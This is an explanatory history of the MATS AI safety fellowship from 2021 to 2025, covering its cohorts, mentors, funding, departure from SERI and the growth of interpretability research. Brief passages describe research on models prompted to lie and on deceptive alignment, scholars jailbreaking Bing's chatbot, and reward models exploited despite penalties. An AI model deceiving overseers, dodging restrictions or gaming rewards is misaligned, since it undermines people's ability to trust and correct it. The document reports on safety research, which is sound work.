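# How the MATS research program left the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and widened its research, 2023–2025

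## A Stanford trial in alignment theory, 2021–2022

MATS is a fellowship for people who want to work on AI safety. It places each newcomer with an established researcher for about three months of full-time research in Berkeley or London, and provides a stipend, housing and computing. MATS now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. It originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, and the program belonged to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford University group concerned with threats to human survival. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. MATS says it has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. It used to call them scholars and now calls them fellows.

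### How a cohort runs

Each cohort is divided into streams, each made up of one or more mentors and the scholars working on their research agenda. In 2022 the mentors selected the scholars. Each mentor supplied a set of selection questions, and applicants had to answer a separate set for every mentor they applied to. Some of the questions were daunting. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, ran a stream with the younger researcher Vivek Hebbar, and one of their problems was to solve alignment outright, given a few simplifying assumptions.

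Selection was this strict because mentors' time was scarce. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the call for the summer cohort, Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z (2022) wrote that they would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Each stream ran its own selection until summer 2026, when MATS introduced a central review in which language models screened and scored about 2,200 applications before the streams ranked the remaining applicants.

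The plan for summer 2022 was four weeks of online reading and discussion at ten hours a week, then a two-week "research sprint" in which mentor and scholar assessed whether they worked well together. Those who passed went to Berkeley for eight weeks of research. They received $6,000 for the online part and $16,000 at the end. Each scholar had about an hour a week with a mentor and usually began on the mentor's agenda before developing their own. Selected scholars could then continue with further months of funded research in an extension phase, which now lasts six to twelve months.

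One reader of the summer call for applications objected that a student who failed the sprint would be left without a summer job, so cautious people might not apply. The reader suggested short rotations among several mentors, as in some doctoral programs, so that a scholar would fail only if every mentor said no. The organizers kept the selection step, and in the following winter's cohort, again only some of those who began the training went on to Berkeley.

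### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and optimization are. Its results are meant to hold for any advanced AI, however it is built. A typical question, which John Wentworth works on, is whether systems selected for success across a wide range of environments must contain a model of the world and something that can be called a goal, and in what form. The selection process could be evolution acting on bacteria or a training algorithm acting on neural networks. Wentworth, an independent researcher who became one of the first MATS mentors, calls an answer to this kind of question a selection theorem.

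The evidence can come from far outside computing. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), the examples of agency include financial markets and the bacterium *E. coli* looking for sugar. Others in agent foundations work differently. The explainer *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?* contrasts this study of existing structures with MIRI's approach, which is to list the properties an ideal agent should have and then look for mathematics that satisfies them.

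Prosaic alignment research assumes that developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine learning methods. One example is *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which MATS lists among the work of its winter 2022–23 cohort. The paper tests whether one can catch a language model lying by asking it about something else. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to give false answers to factual questions, then asked it a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and trained a simple statistical classifier on the replies. The classifier also detected lies by other language models, including some that researchers had trained to lie, without access to the models' inner workings. This method is useful now but may be useless for an AI built on other principles. A proved selection theorem would still apply to such an AI, but a theorem that general may be far from anything an engineer can use.

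This distinction is different from the one between theory and experiment. A researcher who reasons with pen and paper about what training will do to a neural network is doing both prosaic alignment and theory. Much of the early work at MATS was of this kind.

The prosaic side has since split into specialties. Interpretability researchers explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, and those in the mechanistic branch look for the specific computations behind it. Evaluations test, and demos show, models' capabilities and tendencies, especially dangerous ones. "Oversight and control" is MATS's category for research on supervising capable models and limiting the harm a misaligned one could do. Technical governance is technical research that serves policy, such as methods for checking whether a developer follows a rule.

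### The trial of late 2021

SERI began with a trial in the autumn of 2021, with Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, as the only mentor. The organizers asked the discussion leaders of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course run from Cambridge, to recommend promising participants, and interviewed the people they named. The recruits spent six paid weeks, at ten hours a week, on Hubinger's reading list. Each chose a piece of research from Hubinger's selection, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish, and wrote a distillation, a clearer and fuller account of the original. SERI expected ten to fifteen distillations. Hubinger judged them, and participants who wrote good ones could go on to two months of new research on one of the problems he had listed.

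The stated goal was to get more people working on "alignment theory" and eventually to create a community of theorists that could train its own successors. When a reader asked what the term meant, an organizer had no exact definition but described work that would "reason about alignment from first principles" rather than run experiments. This defines the field by its method, so it includes other work besides agent foundations.

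Hubinger's own research concerned what might go wrong inside a neural network during training, above all deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some different goal it has acquired. Although Hubinger worked at MIRI, the best-known center of agent foundations research, this work was about machine learning as people actually practice it. The distillations were more varied in subject. *MATS Program*, LessWrong's list of posts connected with the program, has four from the ten days in December set aside for publication. Cameron Berg wrote about theoretical neuroscience, Oliver Sourbut about motivation and natural selection, and L Rudolf L about learning systems that change the data they will later learn from. Only Callum McDougall's post was plainly about agent foundations. It explained Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that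 very different minds observing the same world will settle on many of the same high-level concepts.

### Summer 2022 and the case for many agendas

The April 2022 call named six mentors: Hubinger, Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao, Alex Gray and Stuart Armstrong. MATS later counted seven mentors and 31 scholars in the cohort. The seventh mentor was probably William Saunders of OpenAI. He supervised Dane Sherburn that autumn in a project on getting language models to criticize their own step-by-step arithmetic, according to *Dane Sherburn*, MATS's profile of the former scholar.

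The new mentors brought a new rationale. Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z described alignment research as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field had not yet agreed on its basic questions or methods, and several agendas looked promising. They therefore proposed to support many agendas at once to "decorrelate failure". For example, if five agendas each have a 10 percent chance of working, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If all five rest on the same assumption, and that assumption determines whether they work, the chance stays at 10 percent however many people join. Agent foundations and prosaic alignment complement each other in this way, because the main threat to prosaic alignment, a change in how people build AI, should not cause agent foundations to fail.

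The argument for supporting several agendas doesn't establish how many places each should get, and it relies on every agenda on the list having a real chance. A program that gave nine places in ten to interpretability and the rest to other agendas could still claim to be diversified. In the same list of beliefs, Kidd and colleagues also called MATS "mentor-centered" and promised to be very flexible about what mentors wanted. Since mentors were scarce, a cohort's agendas depended on who would agree to supervise as well as on what the organizers thought the field needed.

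Of the seven, only Wentworth worked mainly on agent foundations. Hubinger and Armstrong were theorists of other kinds. Armstrong, at the company Aligned AI, studied how an AI should extend human values to new situations. The other four worked mostly with actual models. Gao had helped found EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, and Gray was at OpenAI. Barnes was at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where that year's work on testing models for dangerous abilities grew into the evaluation organization now called METR.

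The posts are a useful check on the count of mentors, which gives a stream of one scholar the same weight as a stream of ten. They look far more theoretical than the list of mentors suggests. LessWrong lists at least three dozen from late June to mid-September 2022, and most are arguments, proposals or distillations. A few are recognizably agent foundations, such as a plan to test a formal definition of an agent. More are about Hubinger's kind of problem (training goals for language models, how deception might arise) or shard theory, the idea that training gives a mind many drives tied to particular situations instead of one overall goal. Few report experiments, though one describes a search for modular structure inside large language models.

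Even Wentworth's scholars worked on topics outside agent foundations. Peter S. Park took part in a research sprint under Wentworth about neural networks that perform equally well despite having wildly different parameters. Another post from the same stream made the prosaic assumption that the first human-level AI would arrive fairly soon and resemble EfficientZero, an existing system that learns to play games.

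The summer cohort's page on the MATS website gives a different impression because it displays two interpretability experiments, both published in 2023. In one, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered odd strings of text that made GPT models misbehave. The other reverse-engineers small networks trained on an algebra problem. Its co-author Neel Nanda was not among the mentors announced for the summer. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the 2022 scholars' later work than of what they did that year.

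### Winter 2022–23

The third cohort was about twice the size, with 58 scholars and 17 mentors. In *SERI MATS Program*, the call for applications published that October, Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) presented the program as an introduction to "the field of AI alignment", and the word "theory" remained mainly in the program's name. The organizers looked for applicants with research experience in a technical subject and a strong wish to work on alignment, "particularly on longtermist grounds", meaning out of concern for the very long-run future. They hoped to train independent researchers, and an applicant with an outstanding proposal could join without adopting any mentor's agenda. Scholars would train online for six weeks and then spend two months in Berkeley, with a possible two more months there or in London.

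A rough sorting of the mentors by what they were mainly working on at the time gives this picture:

| Main line of work | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Wentworth | Wentworth, Soares, Hebbar, Vanessa Kosoy, Andrew Critch |
| Other theory | Hubinger, Armstrong | Hubinger, Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman, Jesse Clifton, Richard Ngo, Victoria Krakovna, Alex Turner, Quintin Pope |
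| Experiments and evaluations | Barnes, Gao, Gray, probably Saunders | Barnes, Nanda, Owain Evans, Dan Hendrycks |

Several of these placements are debatable. Critch also wrote about the social side of AI risk, and Turner and Pope, who originated shard theory, were moving toward experiments. Soares and Hebbar shared a stream. But agent foundations was not the original core of MATS under any reasonable grouping. It had no mentor in the trial, one of seven in the summer and four or five of seventeen in the winter, so its share was growing. SERI founded MATS as a program in alignment theory, mostly of the prosaic kind, and agent foundations joined it a few months later.

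By the winter it had become a substantial part of the work. Magdalena Wache published an illustrated guide to finite factored sets, a mathematical approach to time and causation. Other scholars studied infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. David Matolcsi wrote a long review of the theory, which he called "mostly critical". A lengthy examination of Wentworth's theorems on natural abstraction followed in March 2023.

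Experimental work grew faster, and much of it came from streams led by theorists. Marius Hobbhahn, one of Hubinger's scholars, published on mechanistic interpretability. Turner and several scholars studied a neural network that had learned to navigate mazes and identified eleven channels that tracked the location of its goal. They could partly steer the network by altering those channels. They also found that it pursued several goals depending on the situation, much as shard theory would predict. Scholars organized their own study groups on mechanistic interpretability, linear algebra and learning theory. According to the next call for applications, *SERI MATS—Summer 2023 Cohort*, they also gathered in the office to "jailbreak" Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, or talk it out of its restrictions.

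MATS now displays eight papers for this cohort. Seven report experiments or benchmarks on AI systems, and the eighth is a mathematical paper on how to reward honest predictions when a prediction can change the outcome. None is in agent foundations, but the selection exaggerates the imbalance because scholars in that field mostly published forum posts, which the list leaves out. The list may also include later work. It has a paper on steering the language model Llama 2 whose lead author, Nina Panickssery, is in the summer 2023 cohort according to another MATS listing.

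## Leaving SERI and settling in London, 2022–2025

During its first three cohorts, MATS was not a legal entity. It used SERI's name, and other organizations received its grants. The most important of these was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that mainly helps university groups working on existential risk. BERI takes on tasks that such groups would find difficult or impossible to do through their universities. It served as MATS's fiscal sponsor, which meant that it received and administered money on the program's behalf.

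MATS dropped the SERI name, formed its own corporation and ended its sponsorship by BERI at different times, but later accounts tend to treat these as one event. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, describes the program as "independent by Summer 2023", but that date fits the name change at most.

### The name, the corporation and the sponsor

The program's name was the first thing to change. In April 2023, MATS (2023) was still recruiting for the "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program". The call for applications described a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, supported by Conjecture, an AI company in London, and AI Safety Support, a charity for people entering the field. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS 4.0* (2023), a grant notice from that June, still names SERI as BERI's partner.

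By October 25 the name had changed. The notes to an interview recorded that day, the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Show's *Accelerated training to become an AI safety researcher w/ Ryan Kidd*, list Kidd as co-director of the "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" program, "previously" SERI MATS. The next grant notice, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* (2023), lists AI Safety Support in place of SERI. The new ampersand separated "alignment" from "theory", and MATS kept this name until it changed the wording again in 2026.

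MATS's website points to two different years for its incorporation. Its *Financial Transparency* page includes a Form 990-N for 2023, the short annual notice that small tax-exempt organizations file in the United States, which implies that MATS Research Inc. existed by the end of that year. But its page about the summer 2024 cohort connects its incorporation as a 501(c)(3), the American legal category for charities, with that cohort. Both can be right if the founders registered a corporation in 2023 and the tax authorities recognized it as a charity in 2024, since such recognition can be backdated.

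Donors were also unsure of MATS's legal status at the time. Around early 2024, Craig Falls asked on MATS's page at Manifund, a crowdfunding platform, whether the program was a 501(c)(3). Austin Chen, replying for Manifund, did not know. By then, Falls had worked out that donors could send the money to BERI and mention MATS.

The sponsorship formally ended at about the same time. According to MATS, BERI was its sponsor "prior to 2024", but BERI took more than a year to transfer the money. It sent MATS Research $1,000 on January 29, 2024, perhaps to test the arrangement, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 followed in May and June, and another of $450,000 in March 2025. AI Safety Support also kept receiving grants for the program after MATS had its own corporation. It received $2,381,609 in May 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 +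 7.0* (2024), and Longterm Wiki lists another $709,567 that October for an extension.

### No published reason for leaving SERI

MATS does not explain why it left SERI in its calls for applications or on its financial page. The reason is also missing from the published notes to Kidd's interviews, including the AGI Show episode, Into AI Safety's *Scaling AI Safety Through Mentorship w/ Dr. Ryan Kidd* and The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. SERI does not seem to have given a public reason either.

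The circumstances are better documented. Open Philanthropy, which paid for most of MATS, had sent its grants for the program to BERI since 2021 and also to AI Safety Support since late 2022. Scholars did their in-person research in Berkeley, across San Francisco Bay from Stanford. Kidd had done alignment research for SERI before running MATS, but by 2023 the program did not depend on Stanford for its offices or its main grants. Leaving would therefore have disrupted little, though that isn't evidence of what Kidd and the other leaders wanted from it.

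### London before independence

MATS was working in London while it still carried SERI's name. In October 2022 Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture $457,380 for the program's extension phase, to provide office space and operations support in London for scholars who had begun in Berkeley. It gave a further $245,000 in April 2023 for the third cohort's extension phase, as listed in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023).

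MATS offered the extension because two months was seldom enough to finish a piece of research. Scholars used the extra four months to complete experiments and write what was often their first publication, with less supervision from their mentors. The extension also gave MATS more time to judge them. Kidd wrote on Manifund that two months was sometimes too short to identify the truly promising researchers.

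Immigration rules were a practical reason to hold this phase in London. Scholars from countries in the US visa waiver program could stay in the United States for up to 90 days, which was enough for two months in Berkeley but not for another four. Britain allowed up to six months of independent research, according to MATS's review of its spring 2024 extension. Some mentors also worked in or near the British time zone, and London had the largest concentration of AI safety researchers outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

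In September 2023 the extension got a more permanent home at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for small research organizations, training programs and individual researchers. LISA's founding team of six included Kidd and Christian Smith, who MATS says co-founded both organizations. Three of the five people on LISA's advisory board, Jessica Rumbelow, Marius Hobbhahn and Callum McDougall, were MATS alumni.

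In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued for a London office partly because London was the only city outside the Bay Area where all the major AI companies had offices. They also pointed to the British government's new AI Safety Institute and to skilled people who could not or would not move to California because of visas, partners or family. They added that many researchers who finished MATS or a relevant doctorate could not find work because there were too few jobs in AI safety, and that working alone made them less productive. LISA was meant to give these researchers colleagues while they looked for a job or started an organization.

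MATS accepted 25 of the 33 scholars from the summer 2023 cohort who applied for the extension. Sixteen of them worked at LISA, two in Berkeley and seven remotely. Henry Sleight, writing for MATS in LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, said that this extension "would not have been possible without LISA". Sleight was on LISA's advisory board and so was not impartial, but the numbers support the claim, since nearly two thirds of the scholars were in London, where MATS had one member of staff.

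The next extension ran from April to July 2024 and had 36 scholars, chosen from 50 applicants. Almost all the growth was outside London. About 45 percent of the scholars, or 16 people, worked at LISA, as in the previous extension, while the number working remotely rose from seven to about 16. Most of the remote scholars cited visas or personal reasons. MATS increased its support in London, where it now had two full-time staff who met scholars weekly, helped them with conference papers and arranged a visit to Google DeepMind.

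MATS followed up about five months later and reached 18 of the 36 scholars. Around three quarters had published a paper, a forum post or code. A third were doing independent research and 22 percent were pursuing doctorates. Three of the 18 had no job, which MATS called a partial failure of its own preparation for the end of the program. It found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to join a leading AI company and then did so. The percentages are rough because half the cohort is missing, but they fit the shortage of jobs that LISA's founders had described.

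In the years when MATS left SERI and BERI, its work in London was mostly the extension. The main program came to London later. In summer 2024, MATS still held the ten-week research phase in Berkeley, but it has since added London as a second site. It also has a British company, MATS Research UK Ltd, whose only member is the American charity.

### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommends grants that other organizations often pay. One of these is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This table shows the grants Open Philanthropy recommended for each cohort, with the money for London listed separately.

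| Cohort | Grants for the program | Recipients | For London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, 2021 | $195,000 | BERI | none |
| Summer 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | $457,380 |
| Winter 2022–23 | $3,585,268 | BERI, AI Safety Support | $245,000 |
| Summer 2023 | $1,669,782 | BERI, AI Safety Support | none listed |
| Winter 2023–24 | $3,373,999 | BERI, AI Safety Support | none listed |
| Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 | $5,763,638 | AI Safety Support, MATS Research | none listed |

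The trial cost little because it had one mentor and was mostly part-time. Open Philanthropy made three grants to cover it, then provided five times as much for the summer 2022 cohort. For the winter cohort, it more than tripled that sum, granting $2,047,268 to BERI and $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support.

It awarded that money in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the exchange's founders, had been one of the largest donors to AI safety, and its closure left many projects competing for money from the remaining funders. The shortage affected MATS one cohort later. For summer 2023, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $1,240,840 and BERI $428,942. The total was less than half the winter amount, although the cohort was slightly larger, at 60 scholars.

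Kidd estimated the cost at about $35,000 per scholar, excluding staff time. At that rate, sixty scholars would have cost about $2.1 million, more than Open Philanthropy had provided. The other main donor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's money. MATS still had to limit places and ration them among mentors. For example, it might give a new mentor a first scholar before giving an established mentor an eighth.

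Open Philanthropy did not explain the smaller grants in its notices, so the evidence linking them to FTX's collapse is mainly their timing. However, Kidd treats the collapse as a stage in the program's history, and the Into AI Safety interview has a chapter on building MATS "Post-FTX".

Funding for winter 2023–24 recovered to roughly the level of a year earlier, with $2,641,368 for BERI and $732,631 from Open Philanthropy for AI Safety Support. MATS still asked the public for money, and donations through Manifund paid for another 8.5 scholars that winter, at $22,400 each. Kidd also expected the summer 2024 budget to fall short of what MATS wanted, but MATS closed that gap before the summer program began.

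MATS received its first large grant in its own name, worth $3,382,029, in June 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) lists another $660,000 in December for the winter scholars' research expenses. In May 2025 Open Philanthropy approved $23.6 million over two years, about 120 times what it had spent on the trial.

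### What independence changed

Once it was a charity, MATS could receive grants directly instead of through BERI, set its own bylaws and conflict-of-interest rules, and own a British company.

MATS's main source of money stayed the same. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave $20,011,710 of the $20,891,404 in cash donations that MATS reports for 2025, or about 96 percent. A multi-year grant can inflate the share for a single year if much of it arrives early, but MATS already depended on this source before 2025. The same calculation for 2024 gives 65 percent of $6.2 million, which is probably too low because it counts BERI as a separate donor. The $1.5 million BERI passed on that year probably came largely from earlier Open Philanthropy grants, and counting all of it as Open Philanthropy's money would raise the share to 89 percent.

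Open Philanthropy also supported much of what surrounded the program. It gave LISA $237,000, and Good Ventures' *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) lists a later grant of £1,268,000 (about $1.65 million). When choosing scholars for the 2023 and 2024 extensions, MATS considered, among other things, whether they had won outside funding, usually from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker. MATS valued this as an independent opinion of the research, but when the funder was Open Philanthropy, the opinion came from the organization that was already paying for most of MATS.

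AI companies also contributed, mostly in computing credits, but their gifts were far smaller than the cash grants. Anthropic gave credits worth about $35,000 in late 2024, and Google gave about $100,000 in November 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI gave about $120,000 worth of access to its products. These gifts are useful to scholars who study the companies' models.

Kidd has repeatedly asked for a wider range of donors, arguing that it would allow larger cohorts and more varied research, and MATS has acknowledged that its funders' preferences partly shape its choice of mentors. So far, donors other than Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and BERI could support only a small program. MATS received $429,694 in cash from them in 2025, which would pay for 17 scholars at the $24,400 that Kidd said in 2024 it cost to add one more.

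## Interpretability and evaluations take the largest share, 2023 to early 2024

MATS ran two cohorts while it was leaving SERI and BERI, with 60 scholars in summer 2023 and 63 in winter 2023–24. Most of the mentors changed between the two cohorts. Evaluations and demos were the most common subject of the final talks in the summer, and interpretability led by a wide margin in the winter. Agent foundations went from four or five mentors in winter 2022–23 to one or two in summer 2023, and then to one, who joined late, in winter 2023–24.

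### Two sets of mentors

For summer 2023, mentors accepted 69 of 461 applicants into a month of online training. Sixty continued to the eight weeks of research, ten of them remotely. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that ten of the 15 mentors were returning from the previous winter. The five new mentors were Ethan Perez of Anthropic, the pseudonymous language model researcher Janus, Nicholas Kees Dupuis, Jeffrey Ladish and Claudia Shi.

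Eight of the mentors whom Kidd and colleagues had announced for winter 2022–23 did not return. All but Barnes were theorists: Soares, Critch, Kosoy, Armstrong, Gorman, Ngo and Pope. Of the agent foundations mentors, only Wentworth and Hebbar stayed.

The program still covered many subjects, and Rocket and colleagues list twelve research agendas. Three were about how models behave: aligning language models, power-seeking in language models, and deceptive AI. Two were about what models can do: evaluating dangerous capabilities and understanding AI hacking. The list also included mechanistic interpretability, shard theory, and cyborgism, which uses language models to extend a human researcher's own thinking. Multipolar AI safety deals with conflict and cooperation among several AI systems. The others were interdisciplinary AI safety, agent foundations, and the closely related "consequentialist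 cognition and deep constraints". The list does not show how large each agenda was, and one mentor took nobody because no applicant was good enough.

Only six of the 15 summer mentors supervised again in the winter:

| Cohort | Mentors |
|---|---|
| Both | Jesse Clifton, Evan Hubinger, Jeffrey Ladish, Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey, Alex Turner |
| Summer 2023 only | Nicholas Kees Dupuis, Owain Evans, Vivek Hebbar, Dan Hendrycks, Janus, Victoria Krakovna, Ethan Perez, Claudia Shi, John Wentworth |
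| Winter 2023–24 only | Stephen Casper, Asa Cooper Stickland, David "davidad" Dalrymple, Shi Feng, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Jesse Hoogland, Erik Jenner, Vanessa Kosoy, David Lindner, Julian Michael, Daniel Murfet, Caspar Oesterheld, David Rein, Jessica Rumbelow, Jérémy Scheurer, Francis Rhys Ward, Andy Zou |

That makes 23 winter mentors, which is the number MATS gives when it names them, but elsewhere it gives 20. MATS does not explain the difference, but four of the mentors (Cooper Stickland, Feng, Michael and Rein) came from one research group at New York University, and counting them as one would give 20.

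The list also changed during recruitment. The October call, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, announced Evans, Perez and Buck Shlegeris, but none of them is among the 23. Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, ran a fellowship called Astra that winter, and competition for mentors may partly explain their absence. Evans and Perez both worked extensively on testing language models, so not having them probably reduced the share of evaluations.

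The winter program had 429 applicants, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6 and 33 percent of the people who applied to them. MATS asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted, and the stipend then fell from the summer's $40 an hour to $30, which made room for about 18 more scholars.

### Theory without Wentworth

MATS published no reason for Wentworth's absence, but it thanked him and David Lorell affectionately at the end of the winter, so the parting seems to have been friendly. There is a little more evidence about Hebbar. Kidd wrote in 2024 that he had wanted the "empirical agent foundations" research of Hebbar and four others to continue at MIRI, which implies that it had stopped there. If so, the field had changed before MATS made any choice about it.

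The winter's one clear agent foundations stream, Kosoy's, came about partly by chance. The first version of the October call had no agent foundations mentor. In a notice to applicants, *Agent foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy explained that "logistical reasons" had delayed the decision to join until the last moment. Kosoy had been planning internships in Israel on the same research but postponed them indefinitely because of the war, and suggested that people interested in them apply to MATS instead.

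Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is an effort to find mathematical guarantees about agents that learn. One paper from the stream, by Ali Cataltepe and Kosoy, is about automata, simple machines that move among a fixed set of states. An automaton with a short description can have exponentially many states, and earlier algorithms for learning about such an environment slowed down as the number of states grew. Cataltepe and Kosoy devised a way to build automata out of parts, so that their complexity follows the length of the description more closely, and proved that they run in a reasonable time under certain conditions. The paper involves no experiments and no existing AI system.

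Besides Kosoy, the later version of the call, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24!*, added Oesterheld, Murfet, Hoogland and Ward. Oesterheld, like Clifton, studied cooperation between AI systems. Murfet and Hoogland used singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how structure forms in a neural network during training. Dalrymple, who was on the list from the start, asked applicants for their favorite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance.

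Theory about machine learning also came from streams better known for experiments. MATS lists a paper by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Garriga-Alonso among the winter's results. Kwa was one of the people whose work at MIRI Kidd had wanted to continue. Developers often train a language model to maximize a reward that a second model, called a reward model, estimates from human ratings. Because the estimate always contains some error, they also penalize the language model for moving too far from its original version. Kwa and his coauthors proved that this penalty can work well if very large errors are extremely rare. If such errors are more common, some versions of the language model can earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original. In the reward models the researchers then examined, very large errors appeared to be rare enough for the penalty to work.

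That list is a poor guide to the balance of the cohort because MATS seems to have mixed the cohorts. It includes two papers written with Krakovna, who was a mentor in the summer but not in the winter.

### How MATS chose mentors and allotted scholars

MATS chose mentors before scholars. Researchers who wanted to supervise submitted a form, and the program's executives judged them mainly on six questions:

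1. How much would supporting this agenda reduce catastrophic risk from AI?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. How much "exploration value" does the agenda have, and could it start a paradigm shift if the field needed one?
4. How much experience does the person have in research and mentoring?
5. What would the person do without support from MATS?
6. How would supporting the person and their scholars affect ideas and talent across the field?

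MATS had used five of these questions in the summer and added the one about trusted experts for the winter. The last two could count against someone who did well on the others. For example, a professor with plenty of doctoral students might have an excellent agenda but gain little from MATS. The sixth question also reflected the program's size. MATS estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, so a cohort of 60 equaled 12 percent of the field. If MATS favored one style of research, it could unintentionally shift the whole field.

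The questions were meant to help MATS build a "diverse portfolio of research bets", continuing its 2022 aim to "decorrelate failure". The value of adding a mentor therefore depended on which mentors were already in the portfolio. MATS described finding the best combination as a complex optimization problem and simplified it by planning one cohort at a time. It would rather pay for another scholar in the current cohort than save the money for a later program, because the best applicants it was rejecting were already strong.

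Each mentor then gave a maximum number of scholars, and MATS executives assigned places according to how much they thought one more scholar would add in each stream. Suppose they valued an experienced mentor's first four scholars at 10, 9, 8 and 7 points, the eighth at 3, and a new mentor's first at 6. The new mentor would get a first scholar after the experienced mentor got a fourth but before they got an eighth. Mentors then picked their scholars using their own tests, because MATS considered them the best judges of who could contribute to their projects.

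This rule does not cap any one agenda's share of scholars. A mentor whom the executives rate highly and who wants many scholars can increase a subject's share more than several mentors with one scholar each. In the winter, money usually limited how many scholars a mentor received. Most mentors received fewer than they had asked for, although two received more than their stated maximum.

The other limit was mentors' time, since 95 percent of them said that another scholar would have taken time from their own projects. MATS tried to reduce the time each scholar took through "research management", which it had tested with Perez's scholars in autumn 2023. A staff member met each scholar every week to ask about progress and obstacles, then wrote a report for the mentor. MATS expected this to let mentors supervise more scholars once there was money for them.

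### Three measures of interpretability's share

Interpretability was the largest subject of the winter cohort on every available measure, but the measures differ considerably:

| What is counted | Interpretability's share, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|
| Mentors | about 8 of 23, or 35 percent |
| Scholars' research | 44 percent |
| Final talks | 52 percent |

The estimate of eight comes from one of the winter mentors, who counted only mechanistic interpretability and left out people who study a model's internals for other purposes. But this definition explains less of the gap than Nanda's unusually large stream, which had ten scholars. The other 22 mentors had 53 scholars in total, or about 2.4 each.

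Interpretability's share of scholars nearly matches its share of mentors once Nanda's stream is removed. If 44 percent of the 63 scholars worked on interpretability, that is about 28 people. Without Nanda and his ten scholars, the field had about 18 of the remaining 53 scholars (34 percent) and seven of the remaining 22 mentors (32 percent). Nanda has argued that the number of scholars is a much better measure of where MATS puts its resources, and for this cohort that is surely right.

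The 44 percent excludes some people who studied interpretability at MATS. Nanda accepted 30 people for a month of training in mechanistic interpretability and chose the ten scholars from among them after a two-week research sprint. The other 20 are not among the 63 scholars.

The figure for talks is higher still, probably because it includes every talk that featured interpretability, even if the main subject was something else. The narrower figure for mechanistic interpretability was 37 percent. Interpretability filled the first day of the two-day symposium where scholars presented their work. Although talks are the most visible measure, they are the least suitable for judging how MATS used its places.

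Eighteen percent of scholars worked on evaluations and demos, and 17 percent worked on oversight and control. The remaining 21 percent, about 13 people, worked on other subjects, including theory.

These figures are not directly comparable with the summer's, when a third of the talks were on evaluations and demos and a fifth on mechanistic interpretability. The summer figures count talks, some of which belonged to more than one category, and they leave out scholars whose work was not presented. The winter's 18 percent for evaluations and 44 percent for mechanistic interpretability count scholars, and its 52 percent also includes interpretability work that isn't mechanistic.

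Interpretability very probably grew between the summer and the winter. The fairest comparison is mechanistic interpretability's share of the talks, which rose from a fifth to 37 percent. Two or three of the 15 summer mentors worked mainly on interpretability (Nanda, Sharkey and, on a broad definition, Turner), compared with about eight of the 23 in the winter. There are no comparable figures for evaluations, and their apparent fall could partly come from counting different things.

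### The dispute over speculative research

The argument about this mix began in December 2023, before the winter scholars arrived in Berkeley, when a reader of the summer retrospective objected to the shares of evaluations and mechanistic interpretability. The reader worried that MATS was "Goodharting", or pursuing a measure of success at the expense of what the measure stands for, and that projects with quick feedback and easily judged results would therefore crowd out more speculative and neglected ones.

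Kidd rejected the charge in a reply published with the retrospective by Rocket and colleagues. Kidd wrote that MATS was "principally a program for prosaic AI alignment at the moment", so most of its research should be of that kind, and that projects that often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value. MATS supported speculative agendas mainly for their exploration value and as a hedge. Kidd's five examples from the summer were agent foundations, cooperation among AI systems, cyborgism, activation engineering (steering a model by altering its internal signals), and simulator theory, which treats a language model as a simulator of many characters. Kidd added that funders' preferences partly determined the choice of mentors, and asked readers to suggest large donors who would fund more speculative work.

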